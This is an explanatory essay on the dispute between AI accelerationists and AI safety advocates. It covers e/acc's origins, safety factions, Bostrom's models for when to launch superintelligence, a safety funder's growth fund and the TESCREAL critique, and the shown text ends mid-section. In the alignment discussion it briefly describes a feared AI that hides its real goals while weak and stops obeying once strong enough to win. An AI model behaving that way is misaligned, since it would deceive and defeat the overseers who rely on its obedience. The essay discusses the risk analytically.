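# What AI accelerationists and AI safety advocates agree on, and what the agreement has produced

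## The two camps and how to tell agreement from shared vocabulary

AI accelerationists want companies to develop artificial intelligence as fast as possible and governments mostly to leave those companies alone. AI safety advocates work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, and many think one could kill everyone or leave humanity with no say over its future. The two camps became public opponents in 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT showed a general audience what AI could do. By September 2026, their quarrel had split Silicon Valley and drawn in President Trump.

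The camps also profess several of the same beliefs. People in both look forward to abundance, a future in which technology makes energy, goods, health and long life cheap and plentiful. They object to state censorship, expect AI to transform the world, and fear that a few people or companies could gain unchecked power. Some of this overlap is real and some is only shared wording. Telling which is which requires some history, because neither camp is as unified as its opponents suppose.

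### How accelerationism began

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced ee-ack), grew out of conversations between two anonymous engineers who posted on Twitter as "Beff Jezos" and "bayeslord". They met in Spaces, Twitter's live audio rooms, and talked about physics, capitalism and where civilisation was heading. In a later Space, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, bayeslord recalled that five or ten people, maybe twenty, listened at three or four in the morning. The group bonded over a dislike of AI safety and of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had come to rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. "We decided to troll them a bit," Jezos recalled, and they chose a name that mocked EA's. Bayeslord also had a more serious worry about a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and read it as a recommendation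 of world government and universal surveillance. Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022 in a tweet that he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", according to *Tech Strikes Back*, The New Atlantis' history of the movement.

The doctrine followed in July, when *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) argued from thermodynamics that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy. The paper describes life and intelligence as products of that tendency, firms and states as larger organisms of the same kind, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that steers resources to whichever of them use them best. It argues that regulators cannot steer such a system because their models are too simple, and that they suppress variety when they try. To explain why that is harmful, it cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's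 theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance of fitness within it. It concludes that people should help the process along.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* doesn't justify the step from "the universe favours this" to "we should assist it". A reader made this point in a comment below it, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because the universe evidently wills the tumour. Fisher's theorem is also about heritable fitness in breeding populations, and beyond calling companies "meta-organisms", *Notes* does little to show that the theorem applies to markets and laws.

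Investors turned out not to need the physics to count as effective accelerationists. In the early-2023 Space, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Jezos that he was unsure whether he was one, and described his view. He said that stagnation had been the great problem since the 1970s and that without growth, politics becomes a fight over a fixed pie, so society should accelerate as hard as it can. When he asked whether that was e/acc, Jezos replied, "Nailed it."

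Andreessen (2023) set out the view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October. He argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth, that free markets are the best way to organise it, and that AI is a universal problem solver. In a section headed "The Enemy", he insisted that his enemies were bad ideas and not bad people, then described a six-decade campaign "against technology and against life" under names including existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, and risk management. The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", in which Jezos and bayeslord come first because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts before letters. The next day, a columnist at Fortune (2023) who said he supported techno-optimism complained that Andreessen had left no room between his own position and the opposite extreme, although managing risks is surely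 compatible with building things.

Six weeks later Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) reported that Andreessen, Garry Tan (who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator), and "several dozen" other prominent Silicon Valley figures had begun aligning with the movement.

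Since then the camp has moved towards what NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide by Katie McQue from September 2026, calls the "tech right". Its members share e/acc's wish for speed and its hostility to regulation, but they also argue that the United States has to beat China. NPR names David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and three founders of a super PAC, a committee that spends money on elections: Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. In e/acc's early days, by contrast, its followers split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll cited by The New Atlantis.

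### AI safety and its divisions

The other camp is older. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, began working on the dangers of AI in 2005. The following year Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started a blog, Overcoming Bias, which led to LessWrong, the forum where people worried about AI gathered. According to The New Atlantis, rich technologists supported this work for years much as a financier supports the arts, without taking it very seriously, until ChatGPT was released.

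Häggström (2024) summarises the central belief in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Häggström, a mathematician who counts himself mostly on the safety side, starts from the premises that people can build a machine vastly better than any human at whatever it takes to seize control of the world, that they could do so before very long, and that without great care the machine may have goals that leave no room for human welfare. Anyone who accepts all three has to worry about "alignment", the problem of giving AI systems goals that fit human values. Häggström concedes that the timing is uncertain and the claim about goals is unproven, but he thinks it would be foolish to ignore either possibility.

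People who accept that argument disagree, sometimes bitterly, about what to do next. Some work inside the companies. Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he felt it took the dangers too lightly, then co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful AI systems. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* notes that critics call this hypocrisy. Others work from outside, in policy groups. One, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter in March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. Another, the Center for AI Safety, published a statement two months later about the "risk of extinction from AI".

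Executives were more willing to sign the extinction statement, which warned that AI might end the human race, than the letter, which called on them to stop work for six months. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) observed that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were missing from the letter. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, as did senior people at Google and Microsoft.

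Campaigners for a pause, meaning an enforced or agreed halt or slowdown, form a separate wing. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told Kaste in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that he had spent perhaps ten years on technical work before he turned to warning the public. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Häggström had already noticed in 2024 that as the expected date of superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) came closer, more people in the field concluded that alignment research would not be enough and that somebody had to slow or stop AI development.

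Individuals also change their positions. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a September 2026 map of the dispute, places Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who have "shifted". Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulation, was describing progress as gradual and manageable by mid-2025, and agreed with Amodei in September 2026 that the pace should slow. Musk signed the pause letter but also founded the AI company xAI. Any statement about what "the safety side" or "the accelerationists" think therefore needs a date and preferably a name.

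### More than two factions

NPR sorts the debate into six groups instead of two. One combines e/acc and the tech right. The "populist right", around the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, worries about jobs, children, religion and the political power of technology companies. "Safetyists" such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton fear catastrophe, as do effective altruists, whom NPR counts separately. The AI ethics camp, whose best-known voice is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wants attention on harms that AI already does, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance. It suspects that talk of extinction distracts from them. The last group regards AI as a "normal technology" and rejects both utopian and dystopian stories.

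The boundaries are rough in places. NPR says effective altruists mostly provide money while safetyists do research and campaign, but it lists Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner, among the effective altruists. For most purposes, both groups can be treated as AI safety advocates with different jobs.

Still, the guide is a useful corrective in one respect. Gebru's camp and Bannon both worry about the concentration of power among technology companies. If a fear is that widespread, we learn little about how close accelerationists and AI safety advocates are by finding it in both.

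People who share a platform may still want incompatible policies. In September 2026 Bannon appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, at a conference in Washington where both demanded restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and China cut off from American AI technology. It is hard to see how a government could negotiate a treaty with China while cutting it off in this way.

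### How the camps talk about each other

Jezos told Andreessen's Space that he had designed e/acc as "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", an optimistic idea that would spread from person to person and crowd out a gloomy one. He did so partly because talented friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much about AI doom, and he had heard of suicides. He also argued in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* that memes shape capital and technology, so anybody who works only on the technology leaves it to others to decide what people will buy, build and vote for.

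The resulting language is harsh. Jezos refers to a "doomer mind virus". Andreessen's manifesto describes deaths that AI could have prevented, if nobody had slowed it down, as "a form of murder". The Standard reports that accelerationists in Washington and on X call the other side a well-financed doomsday "cult" and accuse it of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals.

AI safety advocates can be just as harsh. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that governments might have to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". But Yudkowsky was talking about whoever trains the most dangerous systems, and Coxon was attacking two firms whose chief executives had both signed the extinction statement, so neither man was talking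 about e/acc.

### Whether e/acc is big enough to count

By 2026 some people on the safety side doubted that e/acc was a camp. They could think of few notable members, and the ones they had met disagreed with one another. AI safety advocates already accepted e/acc's public arguments that AI will cure diseases and that technology has mostly done good. In the skeptics' view, journalists who want someone to interview for the other side have kept the movement going, with some help from critics who find it infuriating.

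The available numbers do not settle the matter. Jezos had about 67,100 Twitter followers when Forbes named him, according to Studio Dirt, but following an account takes no commitment, and plenty of people follow those they dislike. Forbes's "several dozen" luminaries had aligned themselves more loosely than by joining anything, and some of those The New Atlantis lists did so by adding "e/acc" to their display names. The sceptics' description of the people who use the label is probably right.

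They are wrong as a description of accelerationists. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, a Spanish survey of the same quarrel, points out that the people in these movements are few but hold positions where decisions are made. Andreessen and Sacks would have their influence in Washington even if the term "e/acc" did not exist. The label matters because e/acc calls itself leaderless, so no one can make a promise on its behalf. Any bargain with AI safety advocates has to come from people such as investors who can move money, founders who can change what a company builds, and officials who can rewrite rules.

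### Four grades of agreement

In March 2023 the musician Grimes joined Jezos and bayeslord in a Twitter Space to ask them to tone things down. The conversation, transcribed as *grimes v. e/acc*, was surprisingly friendly. Grimes thought the differences were mostly rhetoric. Bayeslord saw nothing wrong with alignment work, and Jezos claimed that he and his friends were "probably more pro-alignment than a lot of the doomers".

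The two sides in that conversation shared the word "alignment" but meant different things by it. Jezos explained that, as an engineer, he naturally wanted AI to work for the people who use it. By that standard, a chatbot that reliably follows instructions is aligned. Häggström is worried about a system that follows instructions while it is weak, hides its real goals, and stops obeying once it is strong enough to win. Such a system could meet Jezos's standard until it stopped obeying.

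A yardstick helps here. The one below comes from neither camp, and separates four things that people may have in common when they seem to agree:

1. a word;
2. a claim precise enough to be false;
3. a proposal;
4. a cost that each of them bears for the sake of the proposal.

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" with "election integrity", which everybody supports but defines differently. Suppose two members of a county board both campaign for election integrity. One means keeping ineligible people from voting, and the other means keeping officials from turning eligible people away. Either could get everything on their list and leave the other furious, so they share a phrase without agreeing on what it means.

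Now suppose both accept that fewer than ten ineligible people voted in the county last November. An investigator with the voter rolls could disprove this claim, but accepting it doesn't commit either of them to a policy. She can still support an identification law because six votes decided the race for sheriff, while he argues that the law would keep hundreds of citizens from voting in order to stop fewer than ten ineligible people.

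Next they both vote to count a random sample of paper ballots by hand after every election. This is a shared proposal, and the county will now do something new. They can support it without agreeing on any fact. She may expect the count to expose errors, while he expects it to end rumours.

Finally, they strike a bargain in which each gives up something they would rather have kept. She votes to spend public money on free identity cards for every resident, though she had promised her supporters lower taxes. He votes to require the cards at polling stations, which his supporters hate.

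In this report, convergence means agreement that changes what people propose, fund, build or give up, so only a shared proposal or a shared sacrifice counts. The standard is deliberately high because people can hold the same belief about AI while spending money to defeat each other. Defensive accelerationism (d/acc), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's programme for speeding up technologies that protect people, is interesting largely because it offers the camps something to do together.

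Costs are the hardest of the four to judge from outside. A large AI company that asks for strict licensing may benefit from this apparent sacrifice if it can afford the lawyers and its smaller rivals cannot, which is what accelerationists suspect. The same suspicion applies to accelerationists. Andreessen lists monopolies and cartels among his enemies, and a venture capitalist with money in small companies gives up nothing by opposing large ones. In each case one has to ask what the company or investor would have done anyway.

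## Abundance and the cost of waiting for it

Abundance is the easiest of the shared beliefs to document, because people on both sides have described at length the future they want. Verdon and his followers measure abundance in energy and describe their goal as climbing the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. In the version now common, a Type I civilisation uses roughly the energy available on its planet, a Type II the whole output of its star, and a Type III that of its galaxy. Carl Sagan added a formula for the values in between, K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which puts it at about 0.73. A Type I civilisation would use about 500 times as much, and each full step after that multiplies the total by ten billion.

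Andreessen's manifesto is nearly as ambitious. He wants to bring everyone on Earth up to American levels of energy use and then multiply the result by a thousand. Multiplying even today's total by a thousand would take humanity just past Type I.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the most detailed picture of abundance in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. He guessed that they could fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten. That might bring cures or vaccines for nearly all infectious diseases, an end to most cancers, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He also sketched a "dream scenario" of 20% annual economic growth for poor countries. He wrote that he usually talks about danger instead because he thinks the risks are all that stands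 between humanity and this future.

Yudkowsky wanted such a future, and he co-founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, to bring superintelligence about sooner. He changed course when he concluded that superintelligence might kill everyone. In a series of essays on what he called Fun Theory, he asked what people would do once nobody was sick or poor, since a heaven where nobody has to work might become dull after a couple of months. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, but Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest first using genetic engineering to produce a small team of people clever enough to get the planet safely through the transition to superintelligence.

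Not every safety advocate wants that future. Stop AI, a protest group in California, demands a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would rule out anything that only a superintelligence could provide. The philosopher Émile Torres, who also wants companies to stop trying to build it, regards the dream of a re-engineered humanity spreading through space as a descendant of eugenics. Some of the camp's populist allies dislike the very idea of technological abundance. Still, the best-known advocate of a ban and the head of a leading AI company both hope for much of what Andreessen hopes for.

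### Counting everyone who might ever live

People who want the same future can still disagree about how soon to try for it. Anyone deciding when to build superintelligence has to weigh the good it could do each year against the chance that it kills everyone, and choose whose lives to count. Nick Bostrom has made this calculation twice, 23 years apart. He counted different people each time and came to very different recommendations.

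Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts in a way that an accelerationist could applaud. As he writes, "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms", and energy that could have supported people is running down unused. He then argues as follows:

1. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars to support lives worth living.
2. The number of such lives is enormous. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forfeit more than 10¹³ potential lives, or ten trillion. If people could also live as computer simulations (whether these would count as humanity's heirs is disputed), the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.
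3. Those lives matter as much as ours. It makes no difference that they lie far in the future, that there are already many happy people, or that these particular people will never exist unless somebody acts.
4. Speeding up technology by even one second is therefore worth more than almost anything else a person could do.
5. Extinction, however, would forfeit all of those lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could cause last for years or decades.

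The final step reverses the advice. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. An existential risk, as he defines it, is one that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it can become. He summarizes the lesson as "Minimize existential risk!"

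The value of speed alone supports accelerationism, but comparing the cost of delay with the cost of extinction turns the same argument into a case for caution. The meaning of "astronomical waste" has shifted to match that conclusion. Bostrom coined the phrase for the cost of expanding into space late, but writers now usually use it for the cost of never expanding, according to the entry *Astronomical waste* on an effective altruist wiki.

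Jezos and bayeslord care about the same unused starlight because their thermodynamic argument treats capturing energy as a goal in itself, whereas Bostrom values energy only for the lives it could support. By his reasoning, a galaxy full of machines that used a great deal of power but experienced nothing would be a complete waste, even though it would rank high on the Kardashev scale.

Many people reject the third premise. They want people to be happy but feel no duty to create more happy people, so they don't count the trillions of potential lives as a loss. *Astronomical Waste* also shows that a small cut in existential risk would justify a long delay, but it doesn't show that delaying AI would reduce that risk. Humanity faces other dangers while it waits, such as engineered plagues and nuclear war, and a superintelligence might help to prevent them.

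*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) models that trade-off by weighing background dangers, which accumulate every year, against the one-off danger of switching on a superintelligence. Waiting makes sense as long as another year of safety work improves the odds of survival by more than the background dangers reduce them. If those dangers had, for example, a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, a year's wait would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent from AI. An accelerationist can therefore accept every premise of *Astronomical Waste* and still want to go faster, if he thinks waiting is more dangerous.

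### Counting people now alive

The acceptable delay is much shorter if the calculation counts only people who already exist. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay loses 0.73% of everyone now living. To save as many lives on average as it loses, the delay must reduce the chance that everyone dies by about 0.7 percentage points. A reduction of a full percentage point would therefore justify waiting about sixteen months, whereas *Astronomical Waste* allowed ten million years for the same reduction.

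This is simplified arithmetic, and it needs several assumptions:

- A safe superintelligence ends all deaths, including those from accidents and war, as soon as it arrives. If it could prevent only half of them, the break-even figure would halve.
- An unsafe one kills everybody.
- Every death counts equally, so the sum treats a woman of ninety and a newborn baby alike. It also ignores everything about a life except whether it ends.
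- The risk is low to begin with. If a launch had a 50% chance of killing everyone, half of those who died during the wait would probably have died in the catastrophe anyway, and the break-even figure would fall to about 0.37 points.

Even so, the calculation shows why estimates of the danger matter. To be justified, a one-year wait would have to remove most of the risk for someone who puts the total at 1%, but less than a hundredth of it for someone who puts the total at 50%.

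The last part of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) anticipated this. It considers a "person-affecting" view, on which we owe help to people who exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create extra people harms nobody. Someone who holds that view and thinks people alive today might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology has to weigh their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom thought this should lead her to favour faster development, but he left the weighing itself for later.

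### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which Marginal Revolution shared in a post of the same name in February 2026, weighs the risks of building superintelligence against the cost of waiting for it. Bostrom objects to the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and a slower death without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he remarks that one could equally say that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies.

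His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He gives the average person 40 more years of life without it. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year and implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

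(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the ceiling would fall to 33%.

A second model asks how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ].

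Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which he sets at 2.5% and 0.07%. The rate r describes how fast the risk decays; if research removes a fraction g of it each year, r = −ln(1 − g). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best course is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
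|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. A short wait is enough if research is very fast, while waiting is usually pointless if research is very slow, because people keep dying while the risk hardly changes.

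The bottom row is relevant to the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain and do not expect alignment research to fix that soon. Under those beliefs, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of decades, or no launch ever if research achieves nothing and the risk is above 97%. The model therefore doesn't refute them, but it shows that people who reject their estimates need a different argument for waiting that long.

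The model's death rate of 2.5% a year is also questionable, since the actual rate is about 0.7%. Bostrom chose 2.5% because it gives an average of 40 more years of life. But real deaths are concentrated among the old, and a constant rate moves many of them into the next few years, which exaggerates how many lives a short wait would lose. For a 50% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, using the actual rate raises the best delay from 9 years to about 20. That is too long, because people now alive will die faster as they age, so the best delay on Bostrom's other assumptions is probably between those two figures.

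### Complications

Bostrom then adds features that the simple models leave out. If people care less about the distant future, they value centuries of extra life less, and the best launch date moves later. The date moves earlier if life after superintelligence is much better than life now. Most people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he lets each extra year count for a little less than the one before. With a typical value from health economics, this lengthens the waits but doesn't change the results much. On a rough calculation, it would lower the ceiling in the first model only from 97% to about 93%.

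Bostrom divides the wait into two stages. Before anyone can build a superintelligence, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once one exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress in this second stage, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the second stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before general use.

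He also tries out safety tests that a dangerous system fails more often than a safe one. Instead of setting a fixed launch date, developers would launch soon if the system kept passing and continue working on it if it kept failing. The tests help only if whoever runs the company or the government is willing to act on a bad result.

Even judged purely by self-interest, the best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. Somebody who is 85, or who is poor and in constant pain, has less to lose from a risky launch than a healthy 25-year-old and less time to wait for a safer one. A planner who gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner. Bostrom considers the objection that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more of it. He replies that extra years look unappealing at that age largely because of illness and loneliness,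 which superintelligence is supposed to cure. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### The criticism

Several people on the safety side were dismayed. Zvi Mowshowitz listed the paper under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" in *AI #156 Part 2*, part of his AI newsletter, and called it highly disappointing. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström described the accelerationism he found in the paper and in a recent essay by Amodei as abhorrent. Häggström is 58 and writes that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's reasoning implies that he should be in more of a hurry for AI than younger people who agree with him about the danger.

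One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that the calculation may be correct but assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people will quote it as a general endorsement of acceleration. Bostrom answered that he regards the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible mixture, not as his whole ethics, and thinks it worth finding out what each part implies. In his preface to the forum version, he wrote that he had meant to include an analysis based on minimising existential risk but left it out because the paper was already too long. He added that he might never write it.

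Both have a point. Voters and governments care mainly about people who already exist, so it is useful to know what follows if only those people count. But more people will see the abstract's claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting" than will read the preface. Bostrom's own 2003 view, which gives nearly all the weight to future generations, would support a far longer delay if delay made people safer.

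Life expectancy is also a strange way to judge this kind of gamble, because it comes out the same whether there is a 97% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that 97% of people die. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of people killed. On his simplest model, then, a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would be worth it if the other three gained 1,400 years each. Few people would call that a fair trade, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it. The 97% is the least defensible number in the paper, and his later models deal with some of what the simplest one leaves out.

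### Whether a delay can be undone

Accelerationists reply to calls for caution that delay is itself a risk. Andreessen fears stagnation, and the tech right fears losing to China. Bostrom lists the risks of a pause more carefully. A pause could bring on a recession and make people more hostile to one another. Development could move underground or to states that care less about safety. If researchers kept improving chips and algorithms during the pause, AI could advance in a dangerous leap once the pause ended. A government might also build a powerful apparatus of control to enforce the ban, or make a temporary ban permanent.

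Safety advocates answer that humanity can recover from a late start but not from extinction. A government that waits ten years too long can still allow superintelligence afterward. Yudkowsky has argued for years that engineers usually learn from their failures, but that nobody would survive the first serious failure with superintelligence to learn from it. This is a strong argument for keeping options open, and it doesn't depend on caring about trillions of future people.

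The argument that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction is weaker if you consider the harm to each individual. A woman who dies of cancer in the third year of a pause cannot recover from it. The option to build superintelligence later may also disappear, if a pause hardens into a permanent ban or a rival builds it first and uses it to rule. Safety advocates can respond that if the technology is likely to kill everyone, it matters little which country builds it first. The two sides then disagree about how likely the technology is to kill everyone.

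Bostrom also prefers some kinds of pause to others. He most favours one in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He acknowledges that it would be short, since the leaders are only a few months ahead. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres are idle. He worries more about a worldwide ban, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, because some countries would cheat unless it were strictly enforced, and a strictly enforced ban might never end.

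People in both camps could support a short pause at the last stage without agreeing about the odds. They would still disagree about the years before the pause. Bostrom would often hurry through them, while most safety advocates think companies are most likely to make a fatal mistake during those years.

### A safety funder pays for growth

In March 2025, Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of AI safety work, announced a fund to speed up economic growth and scientific progress and to lower the cost of living. The organization, which has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, promised in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) to spend at least $120 million over three years. Half of that came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The other donors included Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments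 company Stripe.

Parts of the announcement would fit in Andreessen's manifesto. The announcement blames growing regulation, "even well-intentioned", for creating artificial scarcity and slowing progress. Its examples are restrictive zoning, slow environmental reviews, and grant agencies that burden scientists with paperwork and prefer safe projects to ambitious ones.

The organisation had been acting on these views for a decade. Since 2015 it had given almost $27 million to campaigns for more housing, including a group that helped pass New York's largest zoning reform in more than 60 years. City planners expect that reform to produce 80,000 extra homes over 15 years. Since 2021 it had also given over $20 million to speed up science and innovation, some of which helped found the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington.

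Grants since then have been fairly modest. Open Philanthropy lists $900,000 for the Medical Evidence Project, which looks for unreliable medical research. Longterm Wiki's *Roots of Progress Institute* records $100,000 from the fund for a conference on progress, whose four themes were AI, policy, longevity and manufacturing.

AI is otherwise almost absent from the fund's work. Coefficient Giving's page on the fund, *Abundance and Growth*, lists housing, innovation policy, energy, the movements that promote abundance and progress, and newer interests such as clinical trials and government competence. *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth*, by the fund's own team, comes closest to the subject. It argues that if invention speeds up, it becomes more valuable to remove the permits and approvals that keep people from using inventions. Amodei made a similar point about medicine, where a very capable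 AI could design a drug quickly and still have to wait for clinical trials.

The organisation itself links the two subjects more closely. Open Philanthropy's *Inclusive Abundance Initiative Abundance Conference* lists a separate $10,000 grant, for a conference on abundance in housing, energy and infrastructure, under the risks of advanced AI. The grant is small, but its category suggests that somebody there saw a connection. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* announced that Watney would lead both its American AI policy work and the fund. He had co-founded the Institute for Progress, where he worked on AI, science and immigration.

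The cost to the safety camp is modest. Good Ventures' share is about $20 million a year, up from the roughly $15 million it was already giving to the same causes. Some effective altruists objected even to that, because they doubted that speeding up science in general was still a good idea and would have preferred to speed up only the protective kinds.

By the standard of the four grades, the fund is a cost that one side has paid without a bargain. The housing grants began seven years before Jezos announced e/acc, and the funder announced the fund without asking accelerationists for anything in return. The fund does make it hard to sustain Andreessen's charge that people who worry about existential risk are against technology, because one of their largest funders is paying to get houses, power lines and medicines approved faster. The funder makes an exception for the most powerful AI systems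 because it thinks they could kill far more people than a badly planned apartment block could.

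## Whether the future has to include humans

Andreessen and Amodei describe a future of abundance in which people are richer and healthier but still recognisably human. Other influential writers in both camps have looked further ahead, to a time when minds running on computers vastly outnumber humans or replace them. Some critics conclude that accelerationists and AI safety advocates disagree only about the safest way to make humanity obsolete.

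### The TESCREAL thesis

The fullest version of this criticism comes from Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher, and Émile Torres, who used to be a longtermist philosopher. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they asked why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can. They traced the race to seven ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* summarises them along these lines:

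- Transhumanism: people should use technology to live longer, think better and eventually become "posthuman".
- Extropianism: intelligence and life should expand without limit, and free markets will get them there faster than governments.
- Singularitarianism: AI will soon improve itself so quickly that human history breaks off and something else begins.
- Cosmism: our descendants, many of them digital, should spread through space and re-engineer it.
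- Rationalism: people can train themselves to reason better. Many in the community around LessWrong decided that AI was the most important thing to reason about.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good.
- Longtermism: what happens to the enormous number of people who may live in the far future matters more than almost anything happening today.

Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who named transhumanism in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, the first organised group of modern transhumanists, and in 1991 an extropian coined the word "singularitarian". Globaia lists Bostrom and Yudkowsky as extropian figures. Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong.

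*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, lists the traits that the paper attributes to the seven besides shared ancestry: many of the same members, a belief in both paradise and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes that include a fixation on IQ, and rich backers.

E/acc has no letter in the acronym TESCREAL, but Torres discussed it in the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, soon after OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman. On a map of ideologies five feet square, Torres would put e/acc and effective altruism an inch apart, with AI ethics about three feet from both. Torres calls the quarrel between the first two a "family dispute". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, recommends the article and quotes its claim that their visions of the future are "more or less identical".

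### Ancestors, members and aims

Relatives can share ancestors, belong to the same clubs or want the same things, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the others.

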